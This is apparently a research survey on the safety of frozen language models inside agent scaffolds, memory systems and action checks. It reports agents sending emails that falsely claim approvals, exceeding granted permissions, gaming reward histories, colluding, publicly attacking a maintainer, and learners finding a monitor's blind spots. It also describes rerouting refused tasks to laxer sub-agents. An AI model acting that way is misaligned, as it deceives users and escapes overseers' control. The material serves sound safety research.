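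The weaker signal probably does not fully explain the failures, because restoring it did not prevent all of them. Setting the signal back to its level in the matching chat prompt prevented 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were forbidden.

In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all forbidden calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls for harmless requests. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more than which action it takes. It is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

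### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

A model can also refuse in its final answer after it has taken the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira found this in all six models they tested, even when the instructions stressed safety. In one example, a model cited data protection rules while calling the tools that retrieved and exported the protected data.

GPT-5.2 had the largest gap. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, 79% of its refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

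Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude called no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools. Calling no tool is often the right response to a harmful request, though, so this comparison can't separate good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools.

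### Which harmful requests reach a tool

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied whether models call a tool at all. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 8% of the harmful requests and Mistral-Nemo-12B for 90%, with the other five models in between. When asked only to summarise the same pages, every model fetched them at least 95% of the time.

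The researchers then took 147 of the requests and split each into a topic, a requested operation and a level of detail. For example, the topic might be a controlled substance, the operation might be producing it, and the level of detail might be step-by-step instructions. They replaced or removed each part in turn and measured how often the models still called the tool.

The requested operation mattered most, changing the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points. The topic changed it by 8 points and the level of detail by 7. In three closed models, the operation had a larger effect, between 23 and 51 points. These models seem to respond more to what a person wants done than to alarming subject matter, which is what a builder would want. But the operation's effect varied widely, and in Mistral-7B it was slightly reversed.

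Mistral-7B also shows why counting tool calls isn't enough to measure harm. It rarely fetched the page, but it often answered the harmful request from its own knowledge, so 67% of its responses were harmful.

Chat training did carry over to tool use to some extent. When the researchers trained models to refuse the same requests in plain text, several called the tool less often for harmful requests and kept using it for harmless ones, though some harmful calls remained.

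### Why the findings differ

These studies seem to disagree partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Change in safe answers when a scaffold is added | 0.8 to 7.3 points lower |
| Gupta and colleagues | Forbidden calls among requests refused in chat | 10% to 66% |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call | 1% to 28% |
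| Nawal and colleagues | Harmful requests for which the model calls a tool | 8% to 90% |

None of Gringras's scaffolds has a tool that could do harm, and only 125 of the 2,617 questions call for a refusal. A model could therefore become much less likely to refuse with little change in its average score. For example, Llama 4's overall score rose by 0.9 points under map-reduce, while its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

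GPT-5.2 both refused and made a forbidden call in 211 runs. That is 28% of its runs under tool-encouraging instructions, but 79% of the runs in which it refused. The 79% figure is more useful to someone who has just read a refusal and wants to know whether the agent acted anyway.

### Making refusal one of the actions

If models fail to refuse because the scaffold steers them towards tool calls, a scaffold could offer refusal as another tool. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, which is built on this idea. At each step the model writes a plan. It can then write a safety check covering possible harm, whether the action is reversible and whether a tool's output looks suspicious. After that it calls an ordinary tool, gives an answer or calls a refusal tool, which ends the run with a stated reason.

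The researchers trained three open models to use this loop, and the training changed the models' weights. They also tried the loop on GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them, so those results show what the scaffold can do with a frozen model. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent got with malicious tasks.

| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with MOSAIC | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with MOSAIC |
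|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Malicious tasks refused | 0% | 92% | 0% | 91% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 19% | 0% | 24% |
| Successful attacks through the user's prompt | 76% | 21% | 42% | 26% |
| Successful attacks through tool results | 67% | 27% | 3% | 2% |

The scaffold made both models safer, but it also made them refuse about a fifth to a quarter of harmless tasks. The increase in refusals probably overstates the improvement, because GPT-5's harm score was only 0.11 without the scaffold, which is hard to explain if the model never declined anything.

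The protection also came almost entirely from refusals. On the few malicious tasks that the models with MOSAIC didn't refuse, their harm scores were 0.67 and 0.57.

### Searching for a safer scaffold

A program can also search for scaffolds. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) started with seven hand-written scaffolds and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write variations and combinations of them. It scored each new scaffold, kept the best and repeated the process. The model inside the scaffolds stayed the same, so the learning happened in the search.

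The search that rewarded both ability and safety ran for 20 generations on each of three ability tests. The best starting scaffold gave safe answers to 40.8% of attack prompts. The scaffolds chosen from the three searches did so for 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, an average relative improvement of 79.4%.

Some of the gains in safety came with lower scores on other tests. The scaffold that scored 86.0% on safety got 62.0 on a reading test, near the bottom of the starting scaffolds' range of 61.4 to 78.0. Another scaffold reached 95.2% on safety by giving a stock refusal to questions outside its domain, and its helpfulness score fell to 49.6%. The researchers excluded such scaffolds from their main result, but a search that measured only safety would have ranked this one first.

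They also ran the search with a reward for unsafe answers. The most harmful scaffold it found gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. That difference is within the margin of error, so the result mainly shows how unsafe one of the ordinary scaffolds already was.

When the search rewarded only ability, safety changed little, as one would expect from a reward that is neutral about harm.

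Later work shows that a search can easily mislead its designers. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), one search reached a perfect score on its own 30 secure-coding tasks, compared with 46.7 for the original scaffold. The paper does not treat the perfect score as evidence of safety, because a search can write details of its test tasks into the scaffold. In a run without the usual safeguards, the agent immediately targeted the scoring program.

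*EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping 100 tasks hidden from the search and testing the finished scaffolds on them. It also compares scaffolds designed by different language models. These were about equally useful but differed widely in safety, so a builder who uses a model to design scaffolds has to choose that model carefully too.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

Sometimes every agent does its own part properly and nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Both ran on the same Claude model, so any difference between them came from how the scaffold arranged the work.

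In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

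Teams often sacrificed patients by writing programs that missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and about 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

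On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task, they explained the gap less clearly.

The agents were partly following another trained disposition, to stay within their assigned tasks. That is usually good conduct for a programmer assigned one module, but in this team it left nobody responsible for the patients.

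Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, but not equally well across models. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. It brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but teams running on Opus 4.6 were still about 8 points behind on the news task.

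Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both programming tasks involve a trade-off between legitimate goals. Their results show that an arrangement can restore a model's usual priorities, but not that a safety lead would stop a team from carrying out a criminal request.

### Coordinators that learn

The project manager in those teams followed written instructions. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train coordinators to divide work and assign it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that Kimi K2.5 has a trained coordinator for up to 100 sub-agents and that its successor supports 300.

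A literature search found no safety measurements of coordinators trained by reinforcement learning to direct frozen models. Studies of such coordinators tend to measure performance. *AgentOrch* (2026), for example, trained five models to plan complete workflows and scored them on accuracy and error rates. Reinforcement learning made the plans of three of the five models more accurate than training on examples had.

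*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) comes closest to measuring safety. It trained one agent to answer users and another to give feedback on the answers, then measured how often attacks produced unsafe content. Both agents were trained, so the experiment can't show whether a frozen worker would keep refusing under a trained coordinator.

The survey describes a failure in which a coordinator learns to send nearly all its work to a single sub-agent that performs slightly better than the rest. If the reward counts a refusal as a failed task, the sub-agent that refuses least will tend to look like the best performer. The coordinator could then route harmful tasks to it without any change in the sub-agents' weights.

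A coordinator could also reword a refused task and try again. As with best-of-N sampling, repeated attempts make even a rare lapse more likely to occur at least once. Researchers could test for these effects by training a coordinator with frozen workers under each of two rewards, one that counts justified refusals as successes and one that counts them as failures, and comparing how many harmful tasks each system completes.

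## Can accumulated memory change what a frozen model does?

A coordinator trained by reinforcement learning stores what it learns in its weights, but many other agents learn without changing their weights, by writing notes, rules and tools that they read or run in later tasks. What they write can make them less safe, even if every task they learned from was harmless. In tests of seven frozen models, experience from harmless tasks raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 2 to 14 percentage points.

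### Learning without changing the weights

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent with a memory by this formula:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of stored entries the program retrieves for x, θ stands for the frozen weights, and y is the output. The agent learns by changing M.

Das and colleagues, who built the SEABench benchmark, let agents change their instructions, their memory, and their tools and skills. The instructions are files that the model reads at the start of every task. Changes to memory can include how the agent stores, retrieves and condenses earlier interactions. Tools and skills are programs and reusable procedures. After a task, the agent writes down what it learned from the feedback. It then promotes some of these lessons by copying them into its instructions, memory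 or tools so that they affect later tasks.

A promoted lesson can apply far more widely than the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues point out that an update's success in one task shows that it is useful, but not that the agent has permission to reuse it elsewhere. For example, a user may reasonably tell an agent to skip a confirmation once, but if the agent stored this as a general rule, it would also skip confirmations the user would have wanted.

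Tablan and colleagues found with their banking agent that one model can use another's notes. A company that replaces its frozen model but keeps the stored notes may therefore keep the old system's bad habits along with its skills.

### From a shortcut to a breach

SEABench simulates a personal assistant for a fictional woman named Alice Chen. In one run, the assistant used Kimi K2.5 as its frozen model. While learning from earlier tasks, it added this line to its instruction file: "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source".

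The rule is a plausible shortcut. Office work often stalls because nobody has recorded who may approve something, and the assistant received feedback only on whether it completed its tasks.

Later, the user asked for an email telling a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending, with all the relevant background. The assistant wrote that internal approvals were complete and that finance and legal had cleared the case. It also claimed authority to speed up the process and grant five-day extensions. Its original instructions had told it to seek the user's approval. The frozen model was still following instructions, as its developers had trained it to do, including one it had written itself. A paired copy that had learned nothing handled the same request safely.

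Das and colleagues attribute such failures to the learning process as a whole. To show that this line caused the breach, they would have to test an agent that differed only in that line, a test they leave to future work.

### How SEABench finds failures

The assistant works with 89 files of data such as email, calendars, bank records and health data. The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three things the agent can change, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The harms are privacy violations, invented facts, weakened safeguards, and the use of information or permissions in the wrong setting. Each sequence contains five learning tasks followed by five safety tests.

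Das and colleagues ran the sequences on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, and paired each learning agent with a copy that could not change itself. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour rose over a long series of tasks in agents both with and without memory. Researchers who compared only one agent's early and late behaviour could therefore mistake the effect of a change in the tasks for an effect of memory.

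During the learning tasks, each agent had up to three attempts and received feedback on whether it had completed the task, but never on safety. The researchers then switched learning off and ran the safety tests. The agents that had learned completed 340 of 720 tests (47.2%), compared with 257 (35.7%) for their paired copies. The agents that had learned also failed on safety in 316 tests (43.9%), while the copies never did.

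The zero comes from how the researchers chose the tests. They began each sequence with 12 candidate learning tasks and 12 candidate tests. They kept the learning tasks that produced the intended kind of update and the tests that the non-learning agent passed safely. A language model then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that only the learning agent failed. The 43.9% is therefore how often this search found a failure, and ordinary users should expect failures much less often.

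### The size of the effect

The search generated 3,435 candidate tasks, and the full set, including those it later discarded, is a fairer guide. The table is calculated from the totals Das and colleagues report.

| | Non-learning agent safe | Non-learning agent failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent safe | 2,088 | 242 | 2,330 |
| Learning agent failed | 514 | 591 | 1,105 |
| Total | 2,602 | 833 | 3,435 |

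The learning agents failed 32.2% of the time and the non-learning agents 24.3%. More than half of the learning agents' failures were on candidates that the non-learning agents also failed on. Only the non-learning agent failed on another 242 candidates, either because behaviour varies from run to run or because learning sometimes helped.

If learning had no effect, a search could still find many tests that only the learning agent failed, by retrying until one occurred by chance. But chance would produce about as many tests that only the non-learning agent failed, so the two totals over all attempts should be about equal. They differ by 272, which is good evidence that learning made the agents less safe.

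The 7.9-point figure still reflects some selection. The search favoured learning tasks that produced updates relevant to the harm being tested, and ordinary work would produce fewer such updates. The search also rewrote the tests to bring out a difference.

Some of the resulting tests are odd. One asks the assistant to message a friend about possibly being late for dinner and to include insurance numbers and banking details. Grok's learning agent sent the account number, which is a privacy failure, but the user had asked it to. Another tells the agent to apply its "standing preference" for reconstructing missing records. An agent that has learned no such preference may pass partly because it has nothing to apply.

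These choices probably make the difference larger than it would be in everyday use. But each agent learned from only five tasks, while a deployed assistant may learn for months.

### Tests without a search

Zhao and colleagues avoided this selection by using existing benchmarks. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. With a fixed store of experience, all seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. SEABench's 7.9 points are within that range.

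The researchers also tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the change by replacing the retrieved experience with extra standing instructions of the same length. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on BrowserART, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, when the agents kept adding to the store as they worked.

| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Longer instructions instead |
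|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase. Harmless tasks give an agent no reason to refuse, so the memory store fills with examples of completed tasks. Retrieving more entries at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each entry was harmless by itself.

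Some of the increase reflects greater ability rather than a weaker tendency to refuse. The researchers read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the stored examples had only corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had already been trying to carry out the harmful request but had failed for technical reasons. Such cases made up at most 17% of the total on BrowserART and 18% to 39% on the household benchmark.

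Experience can also have the opposite effect. When the memory store included examples of refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also refused more harmless requests. As with adapters, either change is possible with the same frozen weights.

### Tools, instructions and memory

In SEABench, agents that could change their tools failed most often. The table covers the 720 selected tests, so the rates are useful for comparison but not for estimating everyday risk. The last column shows the share of harmful outputs that a monitor of Kimi's written reasoning caught.

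| What the agent could change | Safety failures | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | 54.8% |
| Instruction files | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | 90.0% |
| Memory | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | 88.9% |

A tool can cause harm even when the model makes no unsafe decision while using it. In one sequence, GPT 5.6 Luna wrote a program for organising hiking trips that hid booking references only if the caller turned that option on. When the user later asked for a reply to a hiking club, the agent ran the program and produced two versions of the trip details, one of which showed the references. A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can miss this because the flaw is in the program.

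Instruction files tended to fail because a sweeping rule, such as one that began with "always" or "for all tasks", could take priority over the safety instructions at the top of the file. Memory more often failed because a condensed note no longer included where the information applied, so a fact or permission from one part of the user's life appeared in another.

The ranking depends on the frozen model. With memory, Kimi failed 70.0% of its tests, Luna 22.5% and Grok 18.8%. Kimi accounts for 56 of the 89 memory failures, so a builder using Grok might worry less about memory than the average suggests. Each agent could change only one thing at a time, so the benchmark doesn't show how a bad rule and a bad tool might combine.

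Learning also changed Kimi's written reasoning. Kimi overrode a safety boundary in 20.8% of its reasoning records without learning and in 39.2% with it. The share in which it identified an unsupported claim fell from 24.6% to 11.2%. The selection of tests probably exaggerates both changes, but the results suggest that stored text can affect both whether a model notices a problem and how it responds.

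### When experience rewards the wrong choice

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word *misevolution* for an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. Some of the agents they tested retrained their own weights and became less safe, with one model declining gradually over 200 training steps. Other agents kept their weights frozen and changed only their memory, tools or workflow.

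In one experiment, a coding agent built on a frozen Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and summarised the strategies that had helped. When it then received those summaries along with requests for harmful programs, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, a quarter of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

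Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals back to 66.9% and cut successful attacks to 13.1%. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MemEvoBench* that fixed instructions in the prompt were not enough to protect against misleading memories, including some that attackers had planted.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent in sales, customer service, medicine or finance could see which of its earlier actions had earned good feedback, and that feedback favoured a bad choice. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and the agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memories. With them, the average unsafe rate was 71.8%, or 51.4% when the prompt described the memories as references. Because the histories were designed to encourage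 the bad choice, these rates show how much memory can change a model's behaviour but don't estimate how often it will.

To see whether such histories arise naturally, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the collapse precisely, but the highly rated refund is a plausible cause. One misleading success may be enough to change an agent's behavior, even after 50 rounds of behaving well.

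Reusing tools also caused problems. Agents were given 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, and the agent might write a tool for it. The second had a hidden security risk. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

In the workflow experiment, an automatic search improved the steps an agent followed when programming, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them. But the combining step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the more harmful one.

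### Success on easy problems

An agent can also lose a good habit because it succeeds without the habit. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool when solving mathematics problems. One copy, labelled DPO, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other, GRPO, learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers then froze the weights. The models first solved easy problems that did not require the tool, and then attempted hard problems with a record of their earlier choices and rewards still in the prompt.

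| Model | Tool use, no history | Tool use, after five rounds | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

After five rounds, the two trained copies had lost their lead in accuracy. The results varied considerably from round to round, so the small final differences among the Qwen models mean little. But tool use clearly fell in all three.

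This drift seems to have lowered the model's reward on hard problems, although Han and colleagues call it self-interested because skipping the tool carried a smaller penalty. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5.0 units, with 0.7 deducted for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. From their figures, the GRPO copy's average reward on hard problems works out at about 2.47 units before the drift and 1.97 after it. The model seems to have applied to hard problems what had worked on easy ones. Accumulated experience can therefore weaken a trained habit even when the reward still favours it.

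In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each agent's capital grew by 20% if enough of them colluded and shrank by 20% if it joined an attempt that failed. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required four colluders, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% for the untrained model and 35.7% for a version trained with GRPO not to collude. Both rates rose over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero. With the same frozen weights, collusion rose or fell depending on early feedback. The example transcript describes the choice as sharing or keeping information, so the agents may not have regarded collusion as wrong.

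In a third, more encouraging experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Over six rounds, untrained models increasingly abandoned their roles, but a version trained with DPO to keep to its role kept to it consistently. Training before the weights are frozen can therefore make a disposition withstand later experience, at least in a simple task over a few rounds.

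### Is the frozen model an anchor?

Some designers expect a frozen model to act as an anchor that keeps this kind of learning stable. Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Experience as a Compass*, improve teams of agents by rewriting their prompts. They describe the effect of a new prompt as:

new(y | x) ∝ frozen(y | x) · exp(f(x, y))

Here f measures how strongly the new prompt favours output y for input x. The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so they conclude that the frozen model acts like a KL constraint and keeps updates stable. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same comparison and calls the frozen model "a strong prior".

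The formula fits almost any change, so it does not guarantee stability. If both policies give every output some probability, setting f to ln(new/frozen) always makes the formula hold, however far apart the policies are. A developer who trains with a KL penalty can limit the change by raising β, but no such penalty applies when an agent adds a note to its memory, unless the agent's designers build one in.

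The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* shows how little the comparison guarantees. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, which requires f to favour not refusing by about 4.9. If we count only whether the agent refused, its behaviour diverged from the original by about 1.65 nats, so even a real limit of 2 nats could have allowed that change.

Text can move a model much further. If someone asks a language model to repeat a random string of 20 letters, it will usually do so. Without the request, the chance of that exact string is roughly one in 2 × 10²⁸, even if the model writes only random letters. One line of text has moved the model by about 65 nats, far more than the budgets of 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues tested. A language model gives almost any output a small probability, but that rules out very little, because the right text can make the probability large.

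The frozen weights fix how the model responds to each possible text. The reachable set contains every policy that some set of notes could produce, so the anchor's strength depends on how the model responds to the most persuasive notes the agent might write. A model that refused harmful requests whatever its notes contained would be a strong anchor.

The measurements partly support the idea that the frozen model acts as an anchor when the experience is harmless. In the BrowserART table, Claude is the safest model and Qwen3-8B the least safe, with or without experience. They start 48 points apart, and experience moves no model by more than 16 points, so on that benchmark the choice of frozen model matters more than what the agent has learned. But in the cases that Shao and colleagues wrote, where the histories rewarded harmful choices, models that had been safe in every case without memory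 became unsafe in most of them. Li and Ramakrishnan tested their method on question answering and fact checking, which do not measure whether a model keeps its tendency to refuse.

Another advantage of freezing is that a builder can recover the original model's behaviour by deleting the notes. This works only if the builder finds every copy. An agent may already have turned a bad note into a rule, written the rule into a tool and shared the tool with other agents. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair these later copies, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

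### An agent with an editable instruction file

In February 2026, an agent that could edit its own instructions publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed a code contribution from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives each agent a file describing its personality. Shambaugh noted that the default file includes the sentence "This file is yours to evolve". *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the version that the agent's anonymous operator shared after coming forward. That version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh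 found no sign of a conventional jailbreak.

The operator described switching among models from several providers, while the file carried over between sessions. That makes the file a plausible source of the agent's combative manner, but nobody tested this by running the same events with a different file.

It is less clear that the agent made itself combative. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had entered the file. Spelling mistakes suggest a person wrote parts of it, while other lines resemble AI writing. The operator also denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of steady work by the account, which fits that denial.

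Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. If the agent did act without direction, he thinks the file most likely mixed the operator's wording with the agent's own edits. Only a dated history of the file could show which of them wrote the lines that mattered.

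## Does the frozen part hold better as a final check on actions?

A frozen part can hold better as a final check than as a starting point, provided it makes very few mistakes. In most arrangements described so far, the frozen part acts first and the learner builds on its output, but with a veto the frozen part acts last. In a set of text games, a veto cut an agent's harmful conduct by 39% with an ordinary classifier as the judge and by 96% with a perfect judge. The judge's accuracy matters so much because a learner that compares many actions tends to find the ones the check wrongly allows.

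### A moral check in 25 text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested this on 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. The games give points for solving puzzles and often ignore or reward cruelty. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. Their team spent six months reading the games' source code and rating every harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft, for example, rated 2 and murder 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the ratings for its harm to others in one episode.

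In the agent they tested, a small language model suggests commands and a second network estimates each command's *Q-value*, the future reward the agent can expect after giving it. The agent then picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). The check is a third network, which the researchers trained on everyday moral judgements and then froze. It lowers the Q-value of any command *a* that it flags:

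Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ], with γ = 10

Here *s* is the situation, f(a) is the check's score for how immoral the command is, and τ is a threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

Subtracting 10 divides the odds of a flagged command by e^10, or about 22,000. That is nearly a ban, but a large enough reward could still outweigh it. If the agent valued a flagged command 12 points above its only alternative before the subtraction, it would still choose that command 88% of the time. Deleting flagged commands from the list would prevent the agent from choosing them at all.

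The researchers also tried the same judgements as a penalty in the reward, and they tried a perfect judge that used their own ratings.

| | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as a veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge as a veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Classifier through the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect judge through the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

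The classifier's veto reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64% in one place, apparently because it divides the reduction by the score with the veto instead of the score without it. About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three others. The classifier was weak, scoring an immoral command higher than one that was not immoral only 72.5% of the time. It also read the command without the situation, so it could not distinguish between taking a lamp from an empty cave and taking one from somebody's house.

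The veto barely reduced the agents' scores, but they had few points to lose, since none of them earned even 4% of those available. The expert walkthroughs earned every point and had an average immorality score of 14.12, which suggests that finishing the games requires some harm. A learner good enough to reach the later puzzles would gain much more by getting past the veto.

### A veto or a penalty in the reward

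With a perfect judge, the penalty in the reward left about ten times as much immorality as the veto did. A penalty works only after the agent has done something harmful, lost reward for it, and learned to predict similar losses. The veto acts at the moment of choice, even on commands the agent has never tried, and the classifier's veto reduced immoral acts at every stage of training. The agent can also weigh a penalty against points. The penalty was 0.5, so a harmful act that earned a full point was still worth taking.

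However, the two methods also differed in strength. For this agent, a fully learned penalty of 0.5 lowers the odds of a harmful command by 39%, whereas the veto divides them by 22,000. A larger penalty might have closed much of the gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

The route mattered less with the ordinary classifier. The score was 1.90 when the classifier was used as a veto and 2.15 when it was used through the reward. Keeping the reward route but replacing the classifier with the perfect judge lowered the score by 0.89. A builder with a mediocre check may therefore gain more from improving its judgement than from moving it from the reward to a veto.

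Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a reward penalty has a basic advantage over a veto because it can depend on an action's consequences. Pulling a lever may look harmless but flood a room with people in it. A veto requires predicting the flood. A penalty can be applied afterward, when more is known, but that is too late for the first victims. The researchers suggest combining the two.

### Adding the check after training

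The learner in those games trained with the veto in place. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead added checks to agents that had finished training. They used ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games whose labels mark harms such as deception and killing, as well as attempts to gain power. The agents had trained only to earn points. During play, the system mixed each agent's choices with those of a classifier:

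π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_check(a)

A mixture is weaker than a veto because it can't exclude an action the agent might take unless α = 1, and at that setting the agent has no influence. If the agent would take a harmful action 90% of the time and α is 0.5, the system takes it at least 45% of the time, even if the classifier gives it no probability.

The table gives violations and power-seeking relative to random play, which scores 100.

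| | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Same agent with a check, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Same agent with a check, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Agent trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

The agent in the last row comes from the benchmark's creators. Its "conscience" subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions during training, much like the veto in the earlier games. It kept 93% of the points and avoided most of the extra violations. Adding a check after training instead reduced violations slightly further but lost nearly half the points. Much of the difference is probably because an agent that trains under a check can look for other ways to earn points, while an agent that trained without one knows only the strategies that the check now interrupts.

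The later check can work better against a specific harm than the averages suggest, because each classifier targeted only one kind of harm. At α = 1, the classifier for killing reduced killing to 50, compared with 102 for the agent with the conscience. Such a check would suit a builder who wants to suppress one behaviour without retraining.

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers so they favoured harm, and applied them to the agents with a conscience. Deception and killing rose nearly to the levels of the agents trained only for points. As with detachable safety adapters, the protection depends on who controls the added part.

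### How selection finds a check's errors

Agents in text games choose from a short list, but a stronger learner can compare thousands of candidate actions. Suppose 5% of its candidates are harmful and the check misses one in ten of those, so 0.5% of all candidates are both harmful and approved. If the candidates are independent, the chance that a set of N contains at least one such candidate is 1 − 0.995^N. The last column repeats the calculation for a check that misses one harmful candidate in a hundred.

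| Candidates | Check misses 1 in 10 | Check misses 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

If harm brings more reward than the alternatives, the learner picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one, so the table also gives the rate of harm. Making the check ten times better gives no lasting protection if the learner then considers ten times as many candidates.

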